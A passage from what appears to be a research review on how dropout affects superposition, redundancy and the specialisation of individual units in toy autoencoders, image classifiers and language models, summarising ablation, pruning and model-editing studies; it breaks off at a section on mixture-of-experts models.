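Here x lists the strengths of n features, h holds the activations of m hidden units, with m < n, and x′ is the reconstruction. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives a reading for each feature, which is the dot product of h with that feature's direction, and the vector b adds a separate constant to each reading. In the training data, each feature is absent with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by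 feature importance.

Two features can share one hidden unit if their weights are 1 and −1. When only the first is active, the reading for the second is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. This encoding fails only when both are active, because they cancel. With five features and two hidden units, Elhage and colleagues found that the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon, which needs a negative bias b to remove false readings of 0.31.

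Pona (2023) added dropout to h. At p = 0.4, greater sparsity still led to more superposition, but the network with two hidden units stored at most four of the five features, in two opposed pairs. Each pair lay along one hidden unit. Networks with 20 features and five hidden units also showed less superposition with dropout when features were sparse.

The pentagon copes badly with dropout because deleting a unit can make an absent feature read higher than an active one. If the first feature lies along the first unit and only its neighbour, 72 degrees away, is active, removing the second unit cuts the neighbour's reading to 0.10, while the absent first feature still reads 0.31. Rescaling enlarges both numbers equally, and a bias b negative enough to remove the false reading would also remove the true one. When features are arranged in opposed pairs along the units, a deletion can erase a feature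 but can't make it look like a different one. Pona's own explanation is the survival argument, that a feature spread over more units is more likely to lose part of its signal.

The networks with dropout reconstructed their inputs less accurately, and extra training did not close the gap. To test whether they had less superposition only because they had learned less, Pona trained a network without dropout and stopped when it reached the same performance. That network still had much more superposition. At p = 0.15, both performance and superposition were between the two extremes.

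Dropout increased superposition when features differed in importance and were rarely absent. The network then weakly stored some less important features that it would have left out without dropout. When all features were equally important, dropout only reduced superposition. Pona suggests that the increase occurs because dropout disturbs h but not b. Training would then make the network rely more on b for the important features and shorten their directions in h, which would make it easier to fit in others. This explanation is speculative, and the whole study is a forum post without statistics over repeated runs.

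### Whether features line up with units

Like the residual stream, the hidden layer of this autoencoder has no ReLU, so without dropout nothing makes its features line up with units. Dropout sets the units apart from other directions in the layer because it deletes individual units.

A separate forum study trained many autoencoders with two hidden units on equally important features, each present 20% of the time, and recorded the direction of the feature with the longest column in W. Without dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle. Low dropout rates turned them away from the two unit axes, and rates above about 50% lined them up with the axes. The effect was much weaker or absent when features were usually present. The author had expected either little effect or a bias away from the axes, and did not explain the change.

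It isn't obvious that dropout should favour alignment. In a simple case, two opposed pairs of features lie at right angles, with directions of length 1, b is zero, and one feature is active at full strength. If the pairs lie along the units, dropout adds an expected squared error of p/(1 − p), all of it in the reading of the active feature. Turning the pairs by 45 degrees halves the error in that reading, but false readings in the other pair make up the difference. The total is the same at every angle. Any preference must therefore come from finer details, such as the value of b or several features being active together, and these could well favour different angles at different dropout rates. Pona saw alignment already at p = 0.4, with features of unequal importance, so the dropout rate at which the preference changes probably isn't fixed.

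Alignment between features and units affects ablation even when the number of stored features stays the same. Zeroing a unit removes one opposed pair of features if the pairs lie along the units, but damages both pairs if they lie between the units. More generally, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating a set of features can make every unit polysemantic while the features stay at right angles, without any superposition. So a training method could reduce superposition and still make single units harder to interpret. The forum study also found that dropout usually reduced superposition, but at low dropout rates and some levels of sparsity, networks with dropout stored slightly more features per hidden unit.

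### Redundancy and other kinds of noise

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) infer that dropout should encourage redundant codes spread over many units and discourage units that respond to only one feature. This seems to contradict the duplicate local codes. They treat a network as a noisy channel in which each layer can carry an amount of information C. If the code has no redundancy, only C(1 − p)ᴺ survives N layers of dropout at rate p. With an error-correcting code, about C(1 − p) survives regardless of depth. For ten layers at p = 0.1, 35% of the information survives without redundancy, compared with about 90% with error correction.

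However, the local code in their comparison has only one unit per feature. Seven units for the same class are also a redundant code, though a crude one. Marshall and Kirchner trained an image autoencoder with dropout rates of up to 80% and measured how the variance of its activations was divided among directions. Higher rates generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions, as expected from a redundant code. But duplicated specialist units would also produce this pattern, since units that always rise and fall together vary along a single direction. The experiment therefore doesn't show which kind of redundant code networks learn.

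The effects of other forms of noise have been no easier to predict. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training with random noise leads to sparse activations. Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise can also make units polysemantic, even when there are enough units for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes give two features the same unit, and training then strengthens the overlap.

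Recent work on the autoencoder has mostly used adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs altered slightly to cause the largest error. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, the closest parallel to Pona's study, Elimadi (2026) trained autoencoders with 100 features and 20 hidden units, a set-up taken from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Adversarial training made the network drop more features, and those it kept tended to form opposed pairs. In a second test, Elimadi made 70 features thirty times weaker than the other 30. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity. This result may reflect the size of the disturbance more than superposition. By a rough calculation, the permitted change to an input at 90% sparsity was more than four times the largest value a weak feature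 could take.

The similarity with dropout is also limited because adversarial training alters inputs, not hidden units. In image classifiers, Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the estimated number of features when the task was hard or the network narrow, but increased it, sometimes doubling it, when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity.

### Lower dropout rates and wider layers

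Language models that use dropout commonly have a rate of 0.1, well below most of the rates in these experiments. Results at the closest rates give little reason to expect dropout to make units more specialised in these models. Gale and colleagues counted fewer local codes at 0.2 than at zero, and low rates in the forum study turned features away from the unit axes. There is somewhat better evidence that low rates reduce the number of stored features. Pona found a partial reduction at 0.15. Bereska and colleagues, whose rates included 0.1, found that the number fell steadily as the rate rose, but mainly in narrow networks.

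The neat geometry may also depend on the small size of the networks. Elhage and colleagues suspected that it was partly a peculiarity of their toy model, and Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, associate pairs and polygons with networks that have only a few hidden units and a few active features. They trained the same autoencoder, without dropout, on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which were active at a time. Narrow networks stored only some of the features. Networks above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, stored all of them. Guo and colleagues predicted these results well by treating the directions of the stored features as almost random, so that each overlaps a little with many others.

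In a network like that, "stops at opposed pairs" has no clear meaning, but we can still estimate the effect of dropout. Two random directions in a layer of m units have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Dropout with rescaling raises the average squared interference to 1/(m(1 − p)), as if the layer had lost a share p of its units. This agrees with the C(1 − p) in Marshall and Kirchner's formula. At p = 0.1 the layer would behave as if it were 10% narrower, which matters if its width is close to the critical value but hardly matters if it is much wider. The estimate assumes that training leaves the directions random, which dropout might well change. Measuring the critical width with and without dropout would test the estimate directly, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

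## Experiments on image classifiers trained with and without dropout

Researchers can check a toy network against known features, but not an image classifier, because nobody can list in advance the features it will extract from photographs. Most researchers instead remove units and see what the network then gets wrong. Two groups did this in 2018 and reached different conclusions about dropout. One concluded that dropout protects a network against losing units only up to the rate used in training. The other found that dropout spread information about each class across a whole layer. The groups used different measures and looked at different layers, which explains part of the disagreement.

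### Cumulative ablation and the minimum number of copies

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used *cumulative ablation*. They set a growing share of randomly chosen units to zero and plotted the remaining accuracy. If accuracy falls early, the network depends heavily on individual units.

Morcos and colleagues first compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Shuffled labels have no pattern, so a network can only memorise them, and for this reason they measured accuracy on the training images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a collection of over a million photographs), the memorising networks lost accuracy sooner under ablation. They suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network relies on. Among 200 networks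 trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with real labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

They expected dropout to help only up to a point, because a network has no reason to make more copies of a feature than the training rate requires. Suppose that p = 0.1 and the network keeps three copies of each feature, so that dropout removes all three on one training step in a thousand. Removing more units after training then has these effects:

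| Share of units removed | Chance of losing every copy of one feature | Chance that 5 features all survive | Chance that 100 features all survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 96% | 45% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 87% | 6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 51% | almost 0 |

A network that needs a hundred features at once breaks down soon after the training rate, while one that needs five lasts much longer.

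To test the argument, Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units on real or shuffled labels, at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Removing a fraction of units up to the dropout rate used in training barely reduced accuracy. Beyond that rate, accuracy soon fell sharply in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks trained on real labels lost much less accuracy, and the loss was about the same at all three dropout rates.

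These results support the minimum-copies argument only for memorising networks. If it also held for networks trained on real labels, those trained at a dropout rate of 0.3 should have tolerated more ablation than those trained at 0.1. Perhaps recognising a digit requires few features at once, or the wide layers contain many spare copies at any dropout rate. Testing networks trained without dropout would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the test compared only the three dropout rates.

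### Varying the training and removal rates separately

In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) ran a more systematic version of this test. They trained networks with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units on correctly labelled MNIST digits. They independently varied the dropout rate in training and the rate at which they removed random units in testing. Each result is an average over 20 training runs, with 100 random sets of removed units for each trained network.

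Their main measure was the loss on test images. Unlike accuracy, the loss distinguishes an answer given with 99% confidence from one given with 51%. They recorded how it changed as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 images, and found three phases. In the first, which they call eumentia, more data lowers the loss, as it normally does. In dementia, the network has learned the task, but so much of it is removed in testing that more training data raises the loss. This may be because more data makes the network more confident, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. In amentia, dropout during training is so heavy that the network never learns, and more data makes no difference.

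At a training dropout rate of 0.1, the boundary between eumentia and dementia lay at a removal rate of about 0.6, far higher than the minimum-copies argument would suggest. At a training dropout rate of about 0.25, it lay at 0.7. Heavier dropout therefore increased tolerance to removal, but networks trained with light dropout already tolerated a lot. The networks could not learn at training dropout rates above about 0.7. The boundaries shifted with width and depth, but all three phases appeared at every size tested.

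Morcos and colleagues may have missed the extra tolerance because they measured accuracy. Pan and colleagues found that accuracy fell too gradually for them to locate the boundary. But both studies removed units at random, so neither shows whether the surviving information is stored in copies or in a code spread over many units.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether the most specialised units matter most. For each unit, they took the average activation on the class that activates it most, μ_max, and the average on all other classes, μ_rest, and defined *class selectivity* as

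selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. This standard is looser than the one for local codes in synthetic networks, because a unit can have a high average response to one class and still respond strongly to many images from others.

On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, whereas a network that relied mainly on selective units should show a strong positive correlation. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed none.

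Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread within each batch of training images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it withstood cumulative ablation much better than networks trained without it. Their units were less selective but carried more information about the class, which suggests that each unit responded to several classes. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might be harmful.

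Part of the weak correlation may come from ranking units from different layers together. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small networks with and without dropout and removed units in order of how much information each carried about the class. Informative units did not appear to be the important ones when they ranked the whole network together, but when they ranked each layer separately, more informative and more selective units were more important, at least in networks with ReLUs.

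They attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose that removing units with selectivities of 0.2 and 0.3 from an early layer lowers accuracy by 8 and 9 points, while removing units with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 from a late layer lowers it by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units the more selective ones appear to matter less. This cannot be the full explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no positive relationship between selectivity and importance. Amjad and colleagues removed many units together, which may reveal effects that single removals miss.

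Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested the causal claim by adding a term to the training objective that raised or lowered selectivity. Lowering selectivity improved the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by over 2%. On CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every model. Image classifiers can therefore do without class-selective units if training discourages them, though a network that has already formed such units may still depend on them.

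### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a single unit can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They studied AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, conv5, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. The overall loss of 0.2 points equals about 73 points summed across the 365 classes, so these two classes account for roughly half of it.

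Other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The two sets of results are compatible because a unit that serves one class in 365 can contribute little to average accuracy, however important it is to that class.

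The worst of 365 losses will often be large by chance, so as a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes of the layer's activation space at random, deleted one of the new axes and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, deleting a unit hurt its worst-hit class more than deleting a random direction did. Class information therefore lines up with units to some extent.

They also used *greedy ablation*, which removes units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduces accuracy on a chosen class. On average, removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. These figures may be slightly inflated, because the search picks units using the same accuracy that it reports. Even so, ten units are only 4% of the layer. Accuracy also drops from the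 first few removals, which would not happen if each class had complete backup copies. Each class seems instead to depend on a small group of units that each contribute something different.

Removing units in pairs can give another sign of redundancy. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a tiny MNIST network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, in which removing one unit could lower overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Removing two units sometimes did more damage than the sum of the two separate removals. In one case, the network recognised more than half of the sixes after either removal alone but misread them after both. Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. Either copied units or a spread-out code with a safety margin, like the ten-unit code in the storage example, would explain it.

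They also removed a quarter of the units in one layer of VGG-19, a larger classifier, and retrained it on ImageNet. After one pass through the 1.2 million training images, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the original, counting an image as correct if its label was among the network's top five predictions. With that much retraining, the network may have relearned the lost features from scratch.

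### What dropout does to the units it acts on

Zhou and colleagues used a method from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) to identify units that respond to a recognisable thing. The method finds the places in a large set of images where a unit is most active (the top 0.5%) and compares them with regions that people have labelled as "bed", "grass" and so on. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues showed that randomly rotating the conv5 representation cuts the number of different concepts its units detect by 80%, although the rotation need not reduce the network's accuracy.

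For the dropout test, Zhou and colleagues trained a second AlexNet that randomly dropped half of the units in conv5. The original already used dropout, but only in the two fully connected layers above conv5, so the comparison concerns *where* dropout acts and not simply whether a network uses it. With dropout on conv5:

- removing any one unit from that layer did much less damage to its worst-hit class;
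- far fewer of the layer's units were interpretable;
- overall accuracy was 2% lower;
- removing single units from conv4, the layer below, did *more* damage to their worst-hit classes.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that dropout scattered class information across the units of conv5. The smaller damage alone does not establish this, because backup copies would have the same effect. The measures have to be taken together:

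| Measure | One specialised unit | Ten units carrying a tenth each | Two specialised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the worst-hit class after one removal | Large | Small | Little or none |
| Interpretable units | One | Perhaps none | Two |
| Loss under greedy ablation | Immediate | Builds up gradually | Only after the second removal |

The fall in interpretable units favours the middle column, since copies of a bed detector would still count as interpretable. Greedy ablation would have been a more direct check, but Zhou and colleagues report it only for the network without dropout on conv5. A dropout rate of 50% is also severe for a convolutional layer, and some of the change could have occurred because the network learned less. The test therefore provides little evidence about a rate such as 10%.

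*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the dissection work, seems to contradict this result. It reports that a network trained without dropout had fewer units that detected objects and more that detected textures, which suggests that dropout encourages more meaningful units.

The position of the dropout may explain the difference. AlexNet normally uses dropout in its fully connected layers, so removing it changes the training of the layers above the convolutional units that the method examines. Dropout above conv5 would then favour object detectors in the convolutional layers, while dropout on conv5 itself breaks them up and moves the specialised units down to conv4. This is plausible because a specialised unit just below the dropout is always active in training and feeds many units in the layer above, so its signal can get through whichever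 of those units dropout removes. Two comparisons on one kind of network are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that a study of a single layer can get either result. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have moved dropout from one layer to another and measured the damage to single classes at each layer.

The evidence on batch normalisation is more consistent. Zhou and colleagues found that, in every convolutional layer, it reduced the damage from removing single units without lowering accuracy. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that it markedly reduced the number of interpretable units. The suggested reason is that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, so that features no longer line up with units.

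### Dropping the most useful units on purpose

Standard dropout removes units regardless of how much they contribute. In *Excitation Dropout*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018) instead removed useful units more often. For each training image, they estimated each unit's share of the evidence for the correct class. They dropped a unit with an average share at the usual rate of 0.5, always kept a unit with no share, and always dropped a unit that supplied all the evidence.

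The targeted version of dropout spread activity across many more units than standard dropout did. Zunino and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On an average test image, 453 of the 2,048 units in the affected layer were active with standard dropout, compared with 943 with the targeted version. The largest share contributed by any one unit fell from 1.1% to 0.5%. On all four datasets, the targeted networks also kept more confidence in the correct class when the researchers removed units after training, whether at random or starting with the most useful. Accuracy also improved, from 28.7% to 35.8% on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes.

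Representations could therefore be much more distributed than standard dropout makes them, even at a rate of 0.5. This is consistent with the theorem that dropout equalises units in linear networks, because the theorem concerns a unit's average contribution over all inputs, and units with equal averages can still be active on different images.

### Modularity under dropout

A third line of work looks only at the weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* treats a network as a map of units joined by connections and divides it into groups, so that as much of the connection weight as possible lies within groups. The score for a division, called the n-cut, is

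n-cut = Σ (weight of connections leaving the group) / (total weight of connections attached to the group),

summed over the groups. With four groups, a quarter of the n-cut is the average share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it. A lower share means a more modular network.

The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units. After ordinary training, a further stage of training removed 90% of the weights. The study trained ten networks for each condition and compared each with 320 versions of itself in which the weights of every layer were shuffled:

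| Dataset | Dropout rate | Weight leaving groups, without dropout | Weight leaving groups, with dropout | Networks more modular than all their shuffles, without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 7 and 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 0.5 | 47.0% | 43.2% | 10 and 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, in grey | 0.2 | 51.5% | 46.0% | 1 and 9 of 10 |

Dropout has a consistent but modest effect. The scores with and without dropout barely overlapped, both before and after weights were removed, but over 40% of the connection weight still crossed between groups. The study describes the trained networks as rather monolithic and does not explain dropout's effect.

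Two papers from the same group have since replaced it. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) confirmed the effect in fully connected networks, using twelve groups instead of four. The effect was less consistent in convolutional networks. Versions of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 were reliably more modular than their shuffled counterparts only when training included both dropout and pruning, and Filan and colleagues note that pruning is not standard practice.

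These groups do not seem to specialise in particular classes, so the finding need not conflict with the scattered class information in conv5. The second paper, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), tested this by removing a group's units from one layer and comparing the damage with that from removing equally many random units from the same layer. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, removing a group's units did between an eighth and a half more damage to overall accuracy on average, depending on how the groups were formed. But the damage was spread more evenly over the classes, and the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit class was roughly a fifth to a third smaller than for random units.

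In most of the networks, Hod and colleagues could construct an image that activated a whole group more strongly than a similarly constructed image activated a random set of units. The units in a group therefore tend to respond to related features of the picture, but the network uses these features for many classes. Dropout could strengthen such groups and still scatter the information about any one class, because the n-cut measures which units are connected, while class damage measures what the network loses when they are removed. Neither paper measured both in networks that differed only in dropout.

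## Comparisons of language models trained with and without dropout

In AlexNet, moving dropout to a different layer changed which units were specialised. Language models are harder to compare because few researchers can afford to train a large one several times. The most direct comparison, by Pochinkov and Schoots, used already-trained models from different developers and suggested that dropout makes units more task-specific. A few later experiments retrained the same model with different amounts of dropout, and their results suggest that dropout gives a model extra copies of its knowledge, or at least makes it less dependent on any one component.

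### How selective pruning chooses units

Pochinkov and Schoots call their method *selective pruning*. They noticed that most units are close to zero on most inputs, so they assumed that a unit matters for a dataset to the extent that its activation departs from zero there. They tried four measures of this importance:

- the share of tokens on which the activation is positive;
- the mean absolute activation;
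- the root mean square of the activation;
- the standard deviation of the activation.

Different measures of a unit's activation can give different results. A unit that is always at 1 has the same mean absolute activation as a unit that is at 10 on one token in ten and at zero otherwise, but their standard deviations are 0 and 3. The forget-to-retain score can use any of these measures, but mean absolute activation worked most reliably, so the main results use it.

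The forget set was computer code from GitHub. The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, with the documents labelled as GitHub code removed. They pruned in 50 steps of 2%, until no units were left, and recalculated the scores at each step from a sample of 100,000 predictions. After every step they measured how often the model's top next-token prediction was correct on each dataset.

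The researchers pruned feed-forward units and attention units in separate runs. Feed-forward units are the hidden units between a feed-forward layer's two sets of weights. Attention units are the numbers that an attention layer has gathered from other words but not yet written to the residual stream. They didn't prune the residual stream, because its coordinates probably don't correspond to particular tasks.

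### Code was hardest to separate in the model without dropout

In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, code accuracy had fallen by about 35% when general accuracy had fallen by 5%. When the loss on code reached 80%, the loss on general text was about 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. An image transformer's ability to recognise birds was easy to separate from its other abilities.

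To compare models, Pochinkov and Schoots recorded the largest gap at any step between the loss on code and the loss on general text. For example, losses of 80% on code and 20% on general text give a gap of 60 percentage points.

| Model | Dropout rate | Largest gap, feed-forward units | Largest gap, attention units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 31.2 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.1 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.8 |
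| Galactica-1.3B | 0.1 | 52.4 | 41.7 | 10.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | None | 46.2 | 46.6 | −0.4 |

Pythia, the only model family trained without dropout, was the hardest to separate, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They concluded that dropout makes units more task-specific, and cited Pona's toy networks in support. They also proposed that dropout in the feed-forward layers explains why feed-forward units were easier to separate than attention units, and that adding dropout to attention units might make them more specialised too.

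A second measure gives a similar picture. It ignores the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten. After 20 steps, the gap for feed-forward units was 65.6 in both OPT and Galactica but only 38.7 in Pythia, while the gaps for attention units were between 35 and 38 in all three. (OPT and Galactica also have identical figures for the removal of whole attention heads, at 15.1, so there may be a copying error.)

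Selective pruning also worked on other skills. In GPT-2 Large, removing 6.5% of the attention units cut the share of toxic responses to a provocative prompt from 3.5% to 0.3%, with little damage to general prediction. In an image classifier with 100 classes, pruning reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero and on mushrooms from 94.7% to 3%, while accuracy on the other classes fell by less than half a percentage point.

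Llama 2 was more fragile. Removing 0.5% of its feed-forward units and 0.5% of its attention units ended the toxic responses and barely changed its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. But after two such steps the score could drop to zero, and Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that they had deleted a few critical feed-forward units. One might expect a model trained without dropout to rely this heavily on a few units, and the reports on Llama-style models don't mention dropout. But Pythia was trained without dropout, and Pochinkov and Schoots describe the losses in their main experiment, which included Pythia, as fairly gradual.

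### Other explanations for the gap

Comparing feed-forward with attention units in the same model is a sensible way to check whether code is simply easier to separate from text in OPT than in Pythia. If it were, the difference should appear in both kinds of unit, and it doesn't. However, Pythia is the only family in the comparison trained without dropout, and its gap from the nearest family with dropout, Galactica, is small. For feed-forward units, Galactica is 6.2 points above Pythia and 7.2 below OPT. The choice of importance measure also changed Galactica's result substantially, although it made little difference for OPT.

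The families also differ in several other ways:

- **Training data.** Pythia's training data was the Pile, so the retain set came from text of the kind it had learned from. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, list the parts of the Pile that they used, and GitHub is not among them, so OPT probably saw much less code. In *Galactica* (2022), 83% of the training tokens come from scientific papers and 6.9% from code.
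- **Activation function.** OPT uses the ReLU, which sets many units to exactly zero. The other three use the GeLU, a smoother function that rarely gives an exact zero. A score based on distance from zero may suit OPT better.
- **Architecture.** The settings that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, published include an option that makes each attention layer and its neighbouring feed-forward layer work in parallel. In OPT, the feed-forward layer reads what the attention layer has just written. This could affect how the two kinds of layer divide up a skill.
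- **Training task.** RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words, using context on both sides, while the others learned to predict the next token.
- **Repetition.** Galactica's training went through its data about 4.25 times. Repeated data can itself make a model more dependent on particular components.

Attention units also have no activation function, so, as in the residual stream, nothing in the architecture ties features to single units. The activation function, rather than dropout, could therefore explain OPT's advantage for feed-forward units. To test this, Pochinkov and Schoots replaced the attention units with other directions calculated from the layer's weights, but pruning these worked no better. Pythia's feed-forward units do have an activation function, so this explanation doesn't show why they had no advantage.

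Even if dropout caused the difference, the units specialised for code could still be redundant. A 2% step removes thousands of units (roughly 3,900 in OPT-1.3B, if each layer has the usual four hidden units per residual coordinate). If dropout had produced several copies of each specialised unit, all the copies would have high scores and the same few steps would delete them together. The result is therefore consistent with either duplicated or single specialist units. It is harder to reconcile with the processing of code being spread thinly over units that also serve general text.

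### Where dropout acts inside a transformer

The inference also depends on which activations dropout removed. The textbook account in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists three places for dropout in a transformer:

1. the output of each attention or feed-forward layer, just before it joins the residual stream;
2. the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others;
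3. the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words at the start.

None of these is a hidden feed-forward unit, which is what selective pruning removes. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.transformer_layer*, part of a library with a recipe for pretraining RoBERTa, has a separate dropout setting for those units, which is zero by default.

Most of the model papers report the same dropout rates. *RoBERTa* (2019) lists rates of 0.1 for "dropout" and "attention dropout" and no other kind. *Multi-armed bandits for resource efficient, online optimization of language model pre-training* (2022) does the same, following its library's recipe. *Galactica* also gives these two rates and specifies no dropout on the embeddings. Biderman and colleagues list a rate of zero for both kinds.

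It is less clear whether OPT was trained with dropout on its hidden feed-forward units. Zhang and colleagues write that they used dropout of 0.1 "throughout", except on the embeddings, and this could include the hidden units. But shijie-wu (2022), in *Remove unused `activation_dropout`*, proposed deleting the setting for hidden-unit dropout from a published OPT model because nothing used it. That proposal concerns the software for running the released model, so it doesn't settle how Zhang and colleagues trained it. Dropout most likely never acted directly on the hidden feed-forward units in RoBERTa or Galactica, and it probably didn't in OPT either.

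The position matters because the penalty in the linear analysis comes from dropping the hidden units themselves. Suppose a feed-forward layer has to add 1 to a single coordinate of the residual stream. At p = 0.1, the penalty is 1/9 of the sum of the squares of whatever dropout can remove:

| | One hidden unit supplies 1.0 | Ten hidden units supply 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout on the hidden units | 0.111 | 0.011 |
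| Dropout on the layer's output | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Dropout on the output acts after the layer has summed its hidden units' contributions, so its effect does not depend on how many units supplied them. It therefore does not directly encourage the layer to spread a feature over its hidden units or to copy it. It does encourage spreading the feature over many coordinates of the residual stream, but selective pruning does not prune those coordinates.

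Dropout on the output could still affect the hidden units indirectly. A hidden feed-forward unit is in a similar position to AlexNet's conv4 units, which became more important to particular classes when dropout acted on the layer above. The unit can write to many coordinates of the residual stream, and dropout leaves most of them intact at each training step. By analogy, dropout on layer outputs might encourage the specialised feed-forward units that Pochinkov and Schoots found.

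Dropout on layer outputs can't explain why feed-forward units were easier to separate than attention units, since it treats the two kinds of layer alike. The proposal to add dropout to individual attention units is still worth testing, but OPT and Galactica didn't have dropout on individual feed-forward units either.

### Retraining the same model: accuracy and editing

In 2025, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in masked words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Some models had dropout only for the first 35% of training. Liu and colleagues kept the data and architecture the same within each comparison.

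Models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout early in training also hurt performance. In the larger Pythia model, loss was lowest without dropout and higher at a dropout rate of 0.3 than at 0.15.

To study how the BERT models stored facts, Liu and colleagues took facts such as "the capital of France is Paris", shuffled the answers within each type of fact, and edited the models to give the new answers. They then tested the edited models on wordings they had not used in the edits. If a model holds several independent copies of a fact, an edit that misses one may leave the old answer in place.

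Liu and colleagues used two editing methods. MEND uses a small trained network to turn the error signal for a new fact into a change in the model's weights. With enough pretraining, it succeeded significantly more often in the models trained without dropout, across five runs, though Liu and colleagues call these models only "slightly more editable". ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations in a few directions at four layers. It worked equally well in models trained with and without dropout.

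Liu and colleagues explain the MEND result by their hypothesis of independent copies, which is nearly the opposite of what Pochinkov and Schoots inferred. The result is consistent with that hypothesis but is weak evidence about location. MEND doesn't identify where a fact is stored, and the models with dropout were worse language models, which might make them harder to edit for other reasons. The ReFT result is weak evidence against extra copies, because one of its edits was at layer 11 of a 12-layer model, where a single change could override copies stored earlier.

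Liu and colleagues chose not to trace facts to particular activations, citing evidence that such methods depend heavily on the input and don't isolate stored knowledge cleanly. They also don't say whether their feed-forward dropout acted on hidden units or on layer outputs. Their experiment is much better controlled than the comparison of model families, but it provides less evidence about single units.

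### Removing whole experts

Jha, Li and colleagues came closer to an ablation test in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026). They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer is made up of many smaller networks (experts) and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They trained models on the same total amount of text but varied how often the text repeated, and applied dropout to layer outputs at rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

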